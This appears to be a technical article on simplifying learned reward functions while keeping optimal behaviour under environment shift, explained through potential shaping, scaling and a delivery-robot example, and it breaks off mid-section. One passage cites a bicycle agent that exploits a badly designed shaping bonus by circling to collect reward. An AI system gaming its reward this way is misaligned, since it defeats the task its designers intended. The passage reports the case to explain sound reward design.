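# Simplifying a learned reward function so that behaviour stays the same when the environment changes

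## What is being simplified, and what has to stay the same

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step an agent takes, higher for steps that serve the task and lower for steps that harm it. In reinforcement learning, the agent is a program that searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. A designer can write the reward function for a board game in one line. Rewards for driving a car or tidying a kitchen are much harder to write by hand, so engineers fit the reward function to data about what people do or prefer. The result is typically a neural network, which outputs a number for any step but no explanation of that number.

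Simplification means replacing the learned reward function with one that a person can read, check or reuse. The new function may assign different rewards, but it should lead the agent to behave the same way. This is fairly easy to arrange in the environment where the learning took place. It is harder when the environment changes (wetter roads, a heavier load, a different building), because a simplification that didn't affect behaviour in the old environment may affect it in the new one.

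### Decision processes, values and optimal policies

Nearly all work on this problem models the environment as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law T(s' | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s' after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state.

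A run through the process produces a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Its return is the sum of the rewards, with one more factor of γ for every step of delay:

G = r(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ r(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² r(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step later counts as 9. The value V^π(s) is the expected return from following policy π from state s, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following π. The advantage, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), is how much better or worse it is to take a first than to follow π from the start. Averaging V^π over the starting states gives the policy a single score, J(π).

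The best attainable value, V⋆, satisfies the Bellman equation

V⋆(s) = max over a of Σ T(s' | s, a) [ r(s, a, s') + γ V⋆(s') ],

where the sum runs over next states s'. For one particular action the sum is Q⋆(s, a), and A⋆(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s) is zero for the best actions and negative for all the others. A policy is optimal if it uses only actions with A⋆ = 0, in every state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this demands more than the highest score J. A policy can reach the top score and still choose badly in states it never visits, and those states begin to matter once the agent starts somewhere new.

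A reward function can take the form r(s), r(s, a) or r(s, a, s'), depending on whether it uses the state alone, the state and action, or also the next state. Averaging r(s, a, s') over the possible next states always gives an r(s, a) with exactly the same values and the same optimal policies. But Skalse and Abate note that the two are equivalent only under the transition law used to compute the average.

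### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot at a depot D has to bring a parcel to a customer C. It can take one of two actions. "Short" is a direct path beside a ditch X. With probability p the robot reaches C and earns +10, and with probability 1 − p it lands in X and earns −10. "Long" always takes the robot to a waypoint W for a reward of 0, and from W it goes on to C for +10. The run ends when the robot reaches C. If it lands in X, a truck tows it away in one more step for a reward of 0, and then the run ends. The discount factor is 0.9, and in training p = 0.98.

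Short is then worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−10) = 9.6. Long gives its ten points one step later, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.0. The optimal policy therefore takes the short path, V⋆(D) = 9.6, and the advantage of long is −0.6. This margin is small and depends on p.

### Where learned rewards come from, and why people rewrite them

Two kinds of data dominate. One is demonstrations: in inverse reinforcement learning an algorithm watches an expert and looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's actions. It needs an assumption about how reward turns into action. The usual candidates are that the expert acts optimally, that the expert picks better actions with exponentially higher probability, or that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness (entropy). The other kind of data is comparisons. People see two stretches of behaviour and pick the better one, and the algorithm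 assumes that they choose stretch 2 over stretch 1 with probability

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns and β sets how reliably people choose. Reward models for language models usually learn from comparisons too, in the form of preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt, as *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes.

Neither source fully determines the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much ambiguity each kind of data leaves, even with unlimited samples, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose an observer sees the robot take the short path every time at p = 0.98 and assumes that it acts optimally. The observer cannot tell whether the penalty for the ditch is 10 points, 30 points or zero, because the short path is better than the long one in all three cases.

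A learned reward may therefore contain numbers that nobody intended, and the first reason to simplify it is to find them before deployment. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, give two objections to the obvious alternative of training a policy on the reward and watching what it does. Training takes a lot of compute in complex environments, and when the policy behaves badly, it is unclear whether the reward or the training is at fault. Reading the reward directly avoids both problems. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, add that objectives may well be simpler than the means of achieving them. They expect this difference to grow as agents become more capable, which is a plausible conjecture.

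The second motive is reuse. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) start from the old idea that a reward describes a task more succinctly than a policy does and transfers better to new settings. Their example is an engineer who wants to use a reward learned from one car in one city to train another car in another city.

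*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several readable forms for a reward function, including a finite state machine and a binary tree whose nodes test the state and action and whose leaves hold rewards. One way to produce a readable form is to fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, to the outputs of the learned reward function. The simple model approximates the original and is not guaranteed to lead to the same behaviour. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) warns that simple representations of this kind can reduce performance. Jenner and Gleave instead choose an equivalence relation between reward functions and a measure of how hard a reward is to read, then search for the most readable reward that is equivalent to the learned one.

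The usefulness of the simplified reward depends on the choice of equivalence relation. If the relation is too strict, the simplest equivalent reward is hardly simpler than the original, and if it is too loose, the reader inspects a reward that would produce different behaviour. Jenner and Gleave want the relation to fit the reward's intended use. A reward that will only be used for one task in one environment can be changed far more than one that also has to work in other environments.

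One way to simplify the robot's reward function is to delete the ditch penalty, leaving 10 points for a delivery and nothing otherwise. The short path is then worth 9.8 at the training value of p and the long path is still worth 9.0, so the robot still takes the short path.

### Three standards of sameness

Whether this counts as the same behaviour depends on the standard.

The first standard is that both rewards have the same set of optimal policies. The delivery-only reward meets this standard in training, but not when p is between 0.90 and 0.95, where the two rewards have different optimal paths. With the original reward, the short path is worth 20p − 10, which is less than the long path is worth once p drops below 0.95. With the delivery-only reward, the short path is worth 10p and stays better than the long path until p drops to 0.90.

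The second standard is that both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard both standards as informative in almost any application. The second implies the first, since identical rankings have the same best policy, but not the other way round. For example, suppose the robot has one more action, "quit", available at D and at W, which ends the run for a reward of 0. If a rewrite gives 9.5 for quitting at D and changes nothing else, the short path is still optimal at 9.6, but quitting moves from last place to second, above the long path.

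If the optimiser always finds the best policy, it doesn't matter whether the rewritten reward changes the order of the others. Real training algorithms don't guarantee this, so Skalse and colleagues consider it prudent to preserve the whole order. Suppose training misses the short path and settles on the next best policy. With the original reward, the robot takes the long path and loses 0.6 points, but with the rewritten one it quits without delivering anything and loses 9.6. When training falls short of the best policy, the second standard at least ensures that both rewards rank the remaining policies in the same order.

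Even the full order does not determine what a particular algorithm will learn. Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state, preserves the order. But it can make the search for a good policy easier or harder, which Jenner and Gleave list as a limitation of their method. Training on two equivalent rewards can therefore produce different policies. They expect this to matter most where optimisation is already difficult, which is the case in many of the environments where people learn rewards.

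The third standard allows behaviour to differ as long as the loss is at most some chosen ε. The loss is the return, measured with the original reward, that the agent gives up by following the policy that is optimal for the simplified one. At p = 0.92, a robot following the delivery-only reward takes the short path, which is worth 8.4 under the original reward, while the long path is worth 9.0. The loss is 0.6, which is acceptable for ε = 1 but too much for ε = 0.5. The loss is largest at p = 0.90, where the two paths are equally good under the simplified reward and a robot that takes the short one loses 1 point. It is zero for every p outside the range from 0.90 to 0.95. So the delivery-only reward fails the first standard in that range but meets the third, with ε = 1, at every value of p.

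At p = 0.95 exactly, both paths are optimal under the original reward, but only the short path is optimal under the delivery-only reward. The loss is zero even though the sets of optimal policies differ, so zero loss is a weaker condition than the first standard. When the simplified reward has several optimal policies, a cautious definition of loss uses the one that does worst under the original reward.

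All three standards have a version for a whole set of environments. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a learned reward "disentangled" with respect to the true reward and a set of transition laws if both rewards have the same optimal policy under every law in the set. They left an approximate version to later work. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give one, in which a reward is ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if its optimal policy loses at most ε under each law. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner tries to minimise the largest such loss over the set. All three groups add an entropy bonus to the return, which removes ties by making the optimal policy unique.

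Nobody can inspect the expert's true reward, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour argue that it is unrealistic to expect a learned reward to agree with it exactly when the number of demonstrations is finite. Simplification is easier because both the learned reward and its simplified version are available, so it is reasonable to require exact agreement between them, and often possible to prove it. Such a proof shows only that the simplified reward agrees with the learned one, including whatever the learned one gets wrong.

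A certificate is a checkable argument that a property holds for every environment in a stated set, so it has to specify both the standard that behaviour must meet and the set of environments. The delivery-only reward can be certified to keep the same optimal policy for every p from 0.96 to 1, but not for every possible p. Jenner and Gleave observe that in practice a reward rarely needs to carry over to all conceivable transition laws, and that knowing what stays fixed may permit a larger class of rewrites.

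### What can shift between training and deployment

Most of the literature studies changes in the transition law, which p represents in the robot example. These changes include wear, weather, new hardware and the gap between a simulator and the real world.

The discount factor can change too, for instance when an engineer raises it so that the agent plans further ahead. If p stays at 0.98 and γ rises from 0.9 to 0.97, the long path is worth 9.7. The short path is worth 9.6 with the original reward and 9.8 with the delivery-only reward, so the two rewards now favour different paths even though nothing physical has changed.

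Skalse and colleagues treat a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself and gives no reward, so a new termination rule is formally a new transition law. Engineers seldom think of it that way when they shorten a time limit or reset a simulator after a crash. If the robot's run stopped after a single step, the long path would earn no reward, because the run would end at W.

Deployment may also make states reachable that never came up in training. If the robot had trained at p = 1, it would never have encountered the ditch, and the learned reward for the ditch would have depended on the learning algorithm's inductive biases. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no guarantee is possible for a learned reward when the reachable states of the two environments differ greatly. A simplified reward can still agree with the learned reward in such states, because both functions assign them values.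 But recorded training runs don't include these states, so they would have to be checked deliberately.

Changes to the starting states are less of a problem. The Bellman equation contains no starting distribution, so V⋆, Q⋆ and A⋆ are the same wherever the agent begins. Two rewards that have the same optimal actions in every state therefore still have them when the starting states change. The strict definition of an optimal policy matters here because it applies to every state. Suppose the "quit" action is available again and the robot follows the policy "short at D, quit at W". From the depot it earns the full 9.6, because a robot on the short path never reaches W. If it starts at W, it earns ten points less than it could. A comparison of top scores from D would count this policy as optimal, but the state-by-state definition excludes it. The order of policies is equally stable. Skalse and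 Abate, who assume that every state is reachable, show that two rewards which agree on the order for one starting distribution agree for all of them.

The size of a loss depends on where runs begin, because J averages over starting states. At p = 0.92, the robot loses 0.6 per run under the delivery-only reward if it starts at the depot, and nothing if it starts at W. A reward fitted to demonstrations has a different weakness, which is that in the setting of *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), the expert's behaviour is evidence only about the states the expert reaches from the training start. Two rewards that explain the same demonstrations may disagree about other states, and a new starting point can lead the agent into those states.

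### Certifying a policy and certifying an objective

When we simplify a reward function, we need to know whether the original and simplified rewards still lead to the same policy when each is optimised again under the deployment law. This matters because the point of keeping a reward function is to optimise it again when circumstances change. Whether the old policy, carried over unchanged, is still optimal after the shift is a separate question, and answering it validates only that policy, not the simplified reward. Lazzati and Metelli note that carrying an expert's policy into a new environment can fail, and Villin and colleagues likewise contrast a cloned policy, which remains tied to its training environment, with a reward, which can in principle transfer.

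The robot example shows that the answers are independent. The first rewrite is the delivery-only reward, and the second doubles the ditch penalty to −20. The table gives the value of the short path under each reward and the path the re-optimised policy takes. The long path is worth 9.0 in every case.

| p | Original reward | No ditch penalty | Ditch penalty doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 (training) | 9.6, short | 9.8, short | 9.4, short |
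| 0.96 | 9.2, short | 9.6, short | 8.8, long |
| 0.92 | 8.4, long | 9.2, short | 7.6, long |
| 0.85 | 7.0, long | 8.5, long | 5.5, long |

At p = 0.96 the old policy is still optimal, but a robot optimising the reward with the doubled penalty now takes the long way round, at a loss of 0.2. At p = 0.85 the old policy performs badly, and all three rewards have the same new optimal policy. Someone who tested only the old policy would have wrongly accepted the doubled penalty at 0.96 and wrongly flagged it at 0.85.

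Fu and colleagues describe the extreme case of using the optimal advantage A⋆ from training as the reward. This reward is valid in the training environment, since the best actions score zero and all others score less. For the robot, it is 0 for the short path and −0.6 for the long one. But these numbers depend on the training value of p. If p falls to 0.90 and the robot optimises again, the rewards stay the same, so it still takes the short path by the ditch, which is now worth 8.0 against 9.0 for the long path. Although A⋆ is formally an objective, in effect it encodes the old policy. In several of their experiments, a reward of this kind did little more than encourage the agent to imitate the expert after the environment had changed.

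The first question is the subject of sensitivity analysis, which operations researchers have used for decades to study how far a problem's data can change before the current solution stops being optimal. The same methods help with the second question when applied to both the original and the simplified reward. If the old policy is the only optimal policy for each reward under a new transition law, then the two rewards agree under that law. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since at p = 0.85 the rewards agree even though the old policy is optimal for neither.

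## Rewrites that are safe under every transition law

Two kinds of rewrite preserve the order of all policies under any transition law, so engineers don't need to test them against the deployment law. One is multiplying every reward by a positive constant, which multiplies every expected return by the same constant. The other is potential shaping, which gives far more room for simplification because it can move reward from one step of a run to another. However, shaping is only safe under certain conditions on the discount factor and how runs end, and a change to either can break those conditions even if the physics of the environment stays the same.

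### Why shaping cancels

Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s', where Φ(s) is the potential of state s. Over a run s₀, s₁, …, s_N the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The sum telescopes because the γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on through the run, leaving only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). In a run that never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In a run that ends, it is zero if Φ is zero in the terminal state. The shaped return is then G − Φ(s₀), and the agent cannot influence its starting state s₀.

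This proof covers one run at a time and contains no probabilities. A new transition law makes some runs more common and others rarer, but each of them still changes by exactly −Φ(s₀). Averaging over runs gives, for every policy π,

V'^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s) and Q'^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s),

so the −Φ(s) cancels out of the advantage, which stays the same. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, points out that shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies too. A policy that was 0.6 points short of the best is still 0.6 points short. Scaling by c multiplies that shortfall by c, so anyone who tolerates a loss of ε has to rescale ε as well.

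Shaping can make a reward harder to read as easily as it can make it simpler. If the delivery robot's potential is Φ(W) = 12 at the waypoint and zero everywhere else, the step from D to W now gives a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, and the step from W to the customer gives 10 − 12 = −2. The long path is still worth 10.8 + 0.9 × (−2) = 9.0 and the short path is still worth 9.6, although someone reading the new rewards might conclude that the waypoint is the goal and the customer is something to avoid.

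A natural choice of potential is the optimal value function V⋆ from training. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, notes that this makes the new value function zero everywhere. For the robot, V⋆ is 9.6 at D and 10 at W. The short path then gives a reward of 0.4 for reaching the customer and −19.6 for landing in the ditch, and the long path gives −0.6 and then 0. At p = 0.98 the short path averages exactly 0, which is more than the long path's total of −0.6, so the robot takes the short path. At p = 0.90 the short path averages 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 19.6 = −1.6, and the robot correctly switches to the long path. This works only if the two outcomes of the short path keep separate rewards. Averaging them at the training value of p gives A⋆, the reward that led the robot to take the short path past the ditch at p = 0.90.

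Shaping can change which of two arbitrary stretches of behaviour scores higher. Under the original reward, a single step from D to C scores 10 and one from D to W scores 0. Shaping with Φ(W) = 12 changes these scores to 10 and 10.8. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited data from noisy comparisons between stretches of any length determine the reward of every possible transition, so a shaped reward would not fit the same data. A shaped reward is therefore a poor substitute for the original when it is used to score short clips rather than to train a policy.

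### No other added term is always safe

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved the result above, that if the added term F has the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the original and shaped rewards have the same optimal policies for every transition law and every original reward. They also proved that this form is necessary: if F does not have it for any Φ, then for some transition law and some original reward, adding F makes the agent choose a suboptimal policy. The course notes credit Porteus (1975) with a similar, earlier result.

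The necessity half concerns shift. A term of the wrong form may do no harm in training, but an engineer who knows nothing about the deployment law can't rule out harm there. Suppose someone adds a bonus of 0.2 for reaching the waypoint W, without subtracting anything later. In training, the long path's value rises from 9.0 to 9.2, still below the short path's 9.6, so the robot behaves as before. But the short path is worth 20p − 10, so the robot now switches to the long path when p falls below 0.96 instead of 0.95. For p between 0.95 and 0.96, it takes the long path even though the short path is better under the original reward.

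Klassen's slides give an example with a learning agent on a bicycle. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal, with no discounting. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the agent can go back and forth forever and gain 1 point per round trip. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in the slides, saw something similar in a more realistic simulation, where the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Potential shaping also adds 3 points for a step forward, but it subtracts 3 for a step back, so a round trip loses 2 points.

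The general proof works by finding two routes along which F adds different totals, then constructing an environment in which the agent must choose between them.

If F depends on the action, then there are states s and s' and actions a and b for which F(s, a, s') exceeds F(s, b, s') by some amount Δ. Suppose the transition law makes both actions lead from s to s' with certainty, and the reward is Δ/2 for b and 0 for a. Action b is then better by Δ/2, but adding F makes a better by the same amount.

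If F depends only on the two states, pick a terminal state E, after which the agent receives nothing. Only one potential can match F on the steps that lead straight to E, namely Φ(s) = −F(s, E) with Φ(E) = 0. Since F is not a shaping term, this potential must fail to match it on some other step, say from u to v. Writing out the mismatch gives

Δ = F(u, v) + γF(v, E) − F(u, E) ≠ 0.

This is the amount that F adds on the detour u → v → E minus the amount it adds on the direct step u → E. Now choose a transition law that gives the agent exactly these two options in u. If Δ is positive, let the original reward pay Δ/2 for the direct step and nothing else. The direct step is better by Δ/2, and after adding F the detour is better by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, put a reward of |Δ|/2 on the detour instead. (When u and v are the same state, the detour is a loop in which the agent can stay forever, and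 the same argument goes through with a gap of Δ/(1 − γ).)

The proof relies on choosing the reward as well as the transition law, so it only partly settles which changes are safe for a particular learned reward. For example, doubling a reward r never changes the order of policies, even though it means adding F = r, which is usually not a shaping term. This is consistent with the theorem because adding the same F to the reward −r/2 gives r/2, which reverses the order. Someone who simplifies one known reward may therefore have more freedom than the theorem suggests.

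Knowing that some transitions are impossible in the new environment doesn't necessarily make more rewrites safe. The 1999 proof allows any transition law, including one that carries a robot across town in a single step, which an engineer can usually rule out. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) consider only laws that stay within a given list of possible transitions. They assume that, for any two states that can follow a given state, the list allows different actions to lead to them. Under this assumption, shaping is still the only added term that always preserves the optimal policies. In a grid world, for instance, knowing that the agent can't jump between distant squares doesn't make any other added term safe if the position of the walls is uncertain.

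Their list specifies which transitions are possible but doesn't limit their probabilities. Such limits help. If the engineer knows that p will stay above 0.97, the 0.2 bonus at the waypoint is harmless, because the short path is then worth more than 9.4 and the long path only 9.2.

Jenner and colleagues also give a way to recognise a shaping term without guessing its potential. A bounded F is a shaping term with a bounded potential exactly when any two infinite runs from the same state have the same discounted total of F. (A run that ends counts as staying in its terminal state forever.) They compare this with a conservative force field, where the energy needed for a trip depends on the end points, not the route. With the potential Φ(W) = 12, the direct delivery D → C gives a total of 0, and the detour D → W → C gives 10.8 − 0.9 × 12 = 0. The waypoint bonus fails the test because its totals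 for these two routes are 0 and 0.2.

The potential must depend only on the state. Some extensions let it depend on the action as well, but then the leftover at the start of the run is −Φ(s₀, a₀), which the agent can influence through its first action. With Φ(D, short) = 1 and zero for everything else, the short path drops to 8.6 and scores below the long one. An optimiser can correct for this by adding the potential back before it compares actions, but a reward function passed on to another team doesn't include that correction.

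### Agreement on lotteries and agreement on policies

Skalse and Abate prove (Proposition 86) that two rewards differ by potential shaping and positive scaling exactly when they rank every pair of lotteries the same way, where a lottery is any probability distribution over infinite runs from one starting state. This is a stricter standard than ranking policies the same way, because it includes lotteries that no policy could produce.

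The proof follows the classic argument for utility functions. Fix a starting state and take the runs with the lowest and highest return under the first reward. Any other run has a return in between, so its return equals the expected return of a lottery that gives the best run with some probability m and the worst run otherwise. The second reward must also make that run and that lottery equally good. For every run from that state, the second return must therefore be a positive multiple of the first plus a constant, G₂ = aG₁ + b. The constant b can depend only on the starting state. Shaping adds the same kind of constant, with Φ(s₀) = −b.

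Some of these lotteries involve choices that no agent faces. A robot can choose the short path, but not whether that path ends at the customer or in the ditch. Two reward functions may rank those two endings differently and still rank all policies the same way under every transition law.

Skalse and Abate give an example of two reward functions in which only action a₁ in state s₁ is rewarded. The first gives 1 if the action leads back to s₁ and 0.5 if it leads to s₂, and the second swaps these amounts. If q is the probability of returning to s₁, the average reward for the action is 0.5 + 0.5q under the first function and 1 − 0.5q under the second. Both are positive for every q. A policy's score is this average multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy takes a₁ in s₁, so both functions rank policies by this count. Under any one transition law, the average rewards differ by a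 positive factor, but that factor depends on the law. The second function's average is twice the first's at q = 0 and half of it at q = 1. No single scaling, with or without shaping, turns one function into the other.

Shaping and scaling are therefore not the only rewrites that preserve the policy order under every transition law. In this example, one could even replace both amounts with a constant 1, which is simpler than either original. Skalse and Abate leave open which other rewrites qualify, and say that finding out would take a closer analysis of how the transition law affects the order.

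Relying on this extra freedom would be risky, because the example only works while a₁ is the only source of reward. Suppose another action also keeps the agent in s₁ and gives a reward of 0.75 each time. At q = 1, a₁ is better than this action under the first reward function (1 against 0.75) but worse under the second (0.5 against 0.75). Learned rewards tend to be non-zero almost everywhere, so shaping and scaling are the reliable rewrites.

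### When the discount factor changes

The shaping term includes the discount factor γ, so a reward shaped for one value of γ contains numbers that cancel only at that value. With Φ(W) = 12 and γ = 0.9, the long path gives rewards of 10.8 and then −2. If an engineer keeps these numbers and lowers γ to 0.5, the long path is worth 10.8 + 0.5 × (−2) = 9.8, so the robot chooses it over the short path, which is worth 9.6. Under the original reward the long path is worth only 5 at this discount factor, so the robot loses 4.6 points.

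In general, a reward shaped with γ₁ and used with γ₂ leaves a residue in the return of

(γ₁ − γ₂) [Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …],

on top of the harmless −Φ(s₀). For the long path this is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, the difference between 5 and 9.8. Raising γ causes trouble as well. Above γ = 0.96 the original reward favours the long path, because the delay costs so little. The shaped numbers favour the short path there, since a higher γ gives more weight to the −2 at the end. The two rewards agree only for discount factors between 0.6 and 0.96.

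A larger potential narrows the range. With Φ(W) = 80, the long path gives rewards of 72 and then −70, so its discounted return is still 9.0 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.89 the return is 9.7, compared with 8.9 under the original reward, so lowering the discount factor by just 0.01 changes the robot's path.

Skalse and Abate use the same mechanism to explain two theorems about learned rewards, with a three-state environment that has one direct route and one detour as their example. Both theorems concern data that is equally consistent with a reward and its shaped versions at the training discount factor γ₁. Demonstrations have this limitation under all three usual assumptions about the expert. Theorem 54 says that such data can't guarantee the right optimal policies at any other discount factor γ₂. The only condition is that the choice of action affects where the agent goes next in at least one state.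 If it never did, the agent would never have to weigh a smaller reward now against a larger one later.

Theorem 55 measures how bad this can get, using a distance between rewards that is 0 when they rank all policies identically and 1, its maximum, when they rank them in opposite order. In any group of rewards that the training data can't distinguish, the largest distance at γ₂ is 1, however close γ₂ is to γ₁. Skalse and Abate stress that this holds for every true reward and doesn't depend on a few odd cases. However, the theorem covers all the rewards that the data allow, and doesn't show that a learning algorithm will typically choose one that contains an enormous potential.

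Unlike the learner in these theorems, someone simplifying a reward chose Φ and can write it down. If the discount factor changes, they can remove the old shaping term and add a new one with γ₂. At γ = 0.5, the first step of the long path then gives a reward of 6 instead of 10.8, and the path has the correct value of 6 − 1 = 5. If they have only the shaped rewards, the gap in value between two policies changes by at most |γ₁ − γ₂| times the range of Φ, divided by 1 − γ₂, so a small change in the discount factor has little effect when that range is small. Replacing the shaping term corrects only the shaping that the simplifier added. If the learning algorithm left a large potential in the reward it produced, the simplified reward contains it too.

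Skalse and Abate mention another option, allowing only reward functions from a restricted class. For example, if each function in the class gives reward for only one transition, no two of them differ by shaping. But this helps only if the true reward function belongs to the class and the algorithm always returns a member of it.

### When a run ends with potential left over

The telescoping sum leaves γᴺΦ(s_N) at the end of the run. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this term can change the optimal policy when runs stop at different states. In its example, an agent chooses between a goal with reward 0 and potential 1,000 and a goal with reward 100 and potential 10. Shaping changes the rewards to 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the goal whose original reward was 0 whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

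A nonzero potential at the goal can change the robot's choice even when there is only one goal, if the routes to it differ in length. Suppose the customer has a potential of Φ(C) = −10 and every other state has a potential of zero. Each delivery then gives a reward of 10 − 9 = 1. The short path has an expected return of 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78 and the long path 0.9 × 1 = 0.90, so the robot takes the long path. The leftover term lowers the short path's expected return by 8.82 but the long path's by only 8.1, because the long path reaches the customer a step later.

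Potentials of this sort can make a reward function very simple. With Φ(C) = −10/0.9, the reward for a delivery is exactly zero, and the only nonzero reward left is the −10 for the ditch. But the robot then avoids the short path at every p below 1, even when the chance of ending up in the ditch is one in a million.

This doesn't contradict the sufficiency theorem, which assumes that the agent stays in a terminal state forever. With Φ(C) = −10, shaping would also have to give the robot 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 point for each further step at C. Those rewards are worth 10 points on arrival and would restore the short path's return to 9.6, but the robot never receives them when the simulator stops at C.

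Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whichever state a run ends, and Skalse and colleagues include the same condition in their definition of shaping. An earlier proposal, to pay no shaping reward on the last step, doesn't work because it moves the imbalance to the states just before the goal. The leftover term is harmless if it is the same for every run, which is the case when there is no discounting and only one terminal state. It also shrinks in long discounted runs, because γᴺ becomes small.

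The condition applies to the state where a run stops, even if a time limit cuts the run off. The earlier potential, Φ(W) = 12, satisfies every condition in training, but suppose the deployed robot's runs stop after one step. The long path now collects 10.8 at the waypoint and stops before the 2 points are deducted, so it beats the short path's 9.6. Under the original reward, the long path would earn nothing in that step. According to Grześ, the potential of W should count as zero in runs that stop there and can keep its usual value in runs that pass through. A fixed table of rewards for (s, a, s') can't distinguish these two cases, so Φ has to be revisited when the time limit changes.

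### Adding a constant to every reward

In a process that never ends, adding the same constant c to every reward is safe at any fixed discount factor γ, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to every return. For example, someone might subtract the average reward so that positive rewards are good and negative ones bad. Adding a constant is equivalent to adding a shaping term whose potential is −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

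When runs end, that potential is not zero in the terminal state, and longer runs receive the constant more times. Adding 1 point per step to the robot's reward until the run ends raises the value of the long path, which takes two steps, from 9.0 to 10.9. The short path usually takes one step, or two if the truck has to tow the robot out of the ditch, so its value rises from 9.6 to only about 10.62. The robot now prefers the long path because it lasts longer. Any constant above roughly 0.68 has this effect at the training value of p.

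A negative constant has the opposite effect and makes the agent hurry. At p = 0.92, the long path scores 9.0 under the original reward and the short path scores 8.4, so the robot should take the long path. Subtracting 1 point per step lowers the long path to 7.1 and the short path to about 7.33, so the robot takes the short path past the ditch instead. In training, the same subtraction only widens the short path's lead, so a test at p = 0.98 would not reveal the problem.

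### Scaling and the entropy bonus

Positive scaling is safe for an agent that maximises expected return. Many algorithms instead maximise the return plus an entropy bonus with weight α. Multiplying the reward by c while keeping α fixed has the same effect on the policy as dividing α by c.

For the robot, whose only choice is at the depot, such an algorithm takes the short path with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.6/α)), which is about 65% at α = 1. Dividing all rewards by 10, so that they fit between −1 and 1, shrinks the advantage from 0.6 to 0.06 and lowers the probability to about 51%. Multiplying the original rewards by 10 raises it to 99.8%. Scaling the rewards therefore changes the robot's behaviour, even though it doesn't change which path is better.

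Shaping doesn't cause this problem because it lowers the entropy-regularised value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), and the action probabilities depend only on differences between these values. Skalse and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind determines the reward up to shaping and next-state averaging, so rescaling the reward can change the policy. The definitions of a transferable reward in the previous section include the same entropy bonus, so a rescaled reward meets them only if α is multiplied by the same factor c. The whole objective is then multiplied by c, and the policy stays the same under every transition law.

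## Rewrites that are safe only under the training transition law

If the environment never changed, an engineer could rewrite a reward much more freely than shaping and scaling allow. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that, under one fixed transition law and discount factor, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling and next-state averaging. Next-state averaging, the addition to shaping and scaling, is defined using the transition probabilities. Even more rewrites are safe if only the optimal policies have to stay the same.

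Most of the rewrites below keep the delivery robot on the short path in training, where p = 0.98, but for different reasons can put it on the wrong path when p changes.

### Next-state averaging

Next-state averaging under a transition law T turns a reward r₁ into a reward r₂ that satisfies

Σ T(s' | s, a) r₂(s, a, s') = Σ T(s' | s, a) r₁(s, a, s')

for every state s and action a, where the sums run over next states s'. Reward can move from one possible next state to another as long as the expected reward of the action stays the same.

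Averaging the reward over next states is harmless in training because the Bellman equation uses the reward only through this average. Skalse and colleagues prove that the averaging leaves the Q-function of every policy unchanged, and that no other rewrite does. Even potential shaping shifts the Q-function by −Φ(s).

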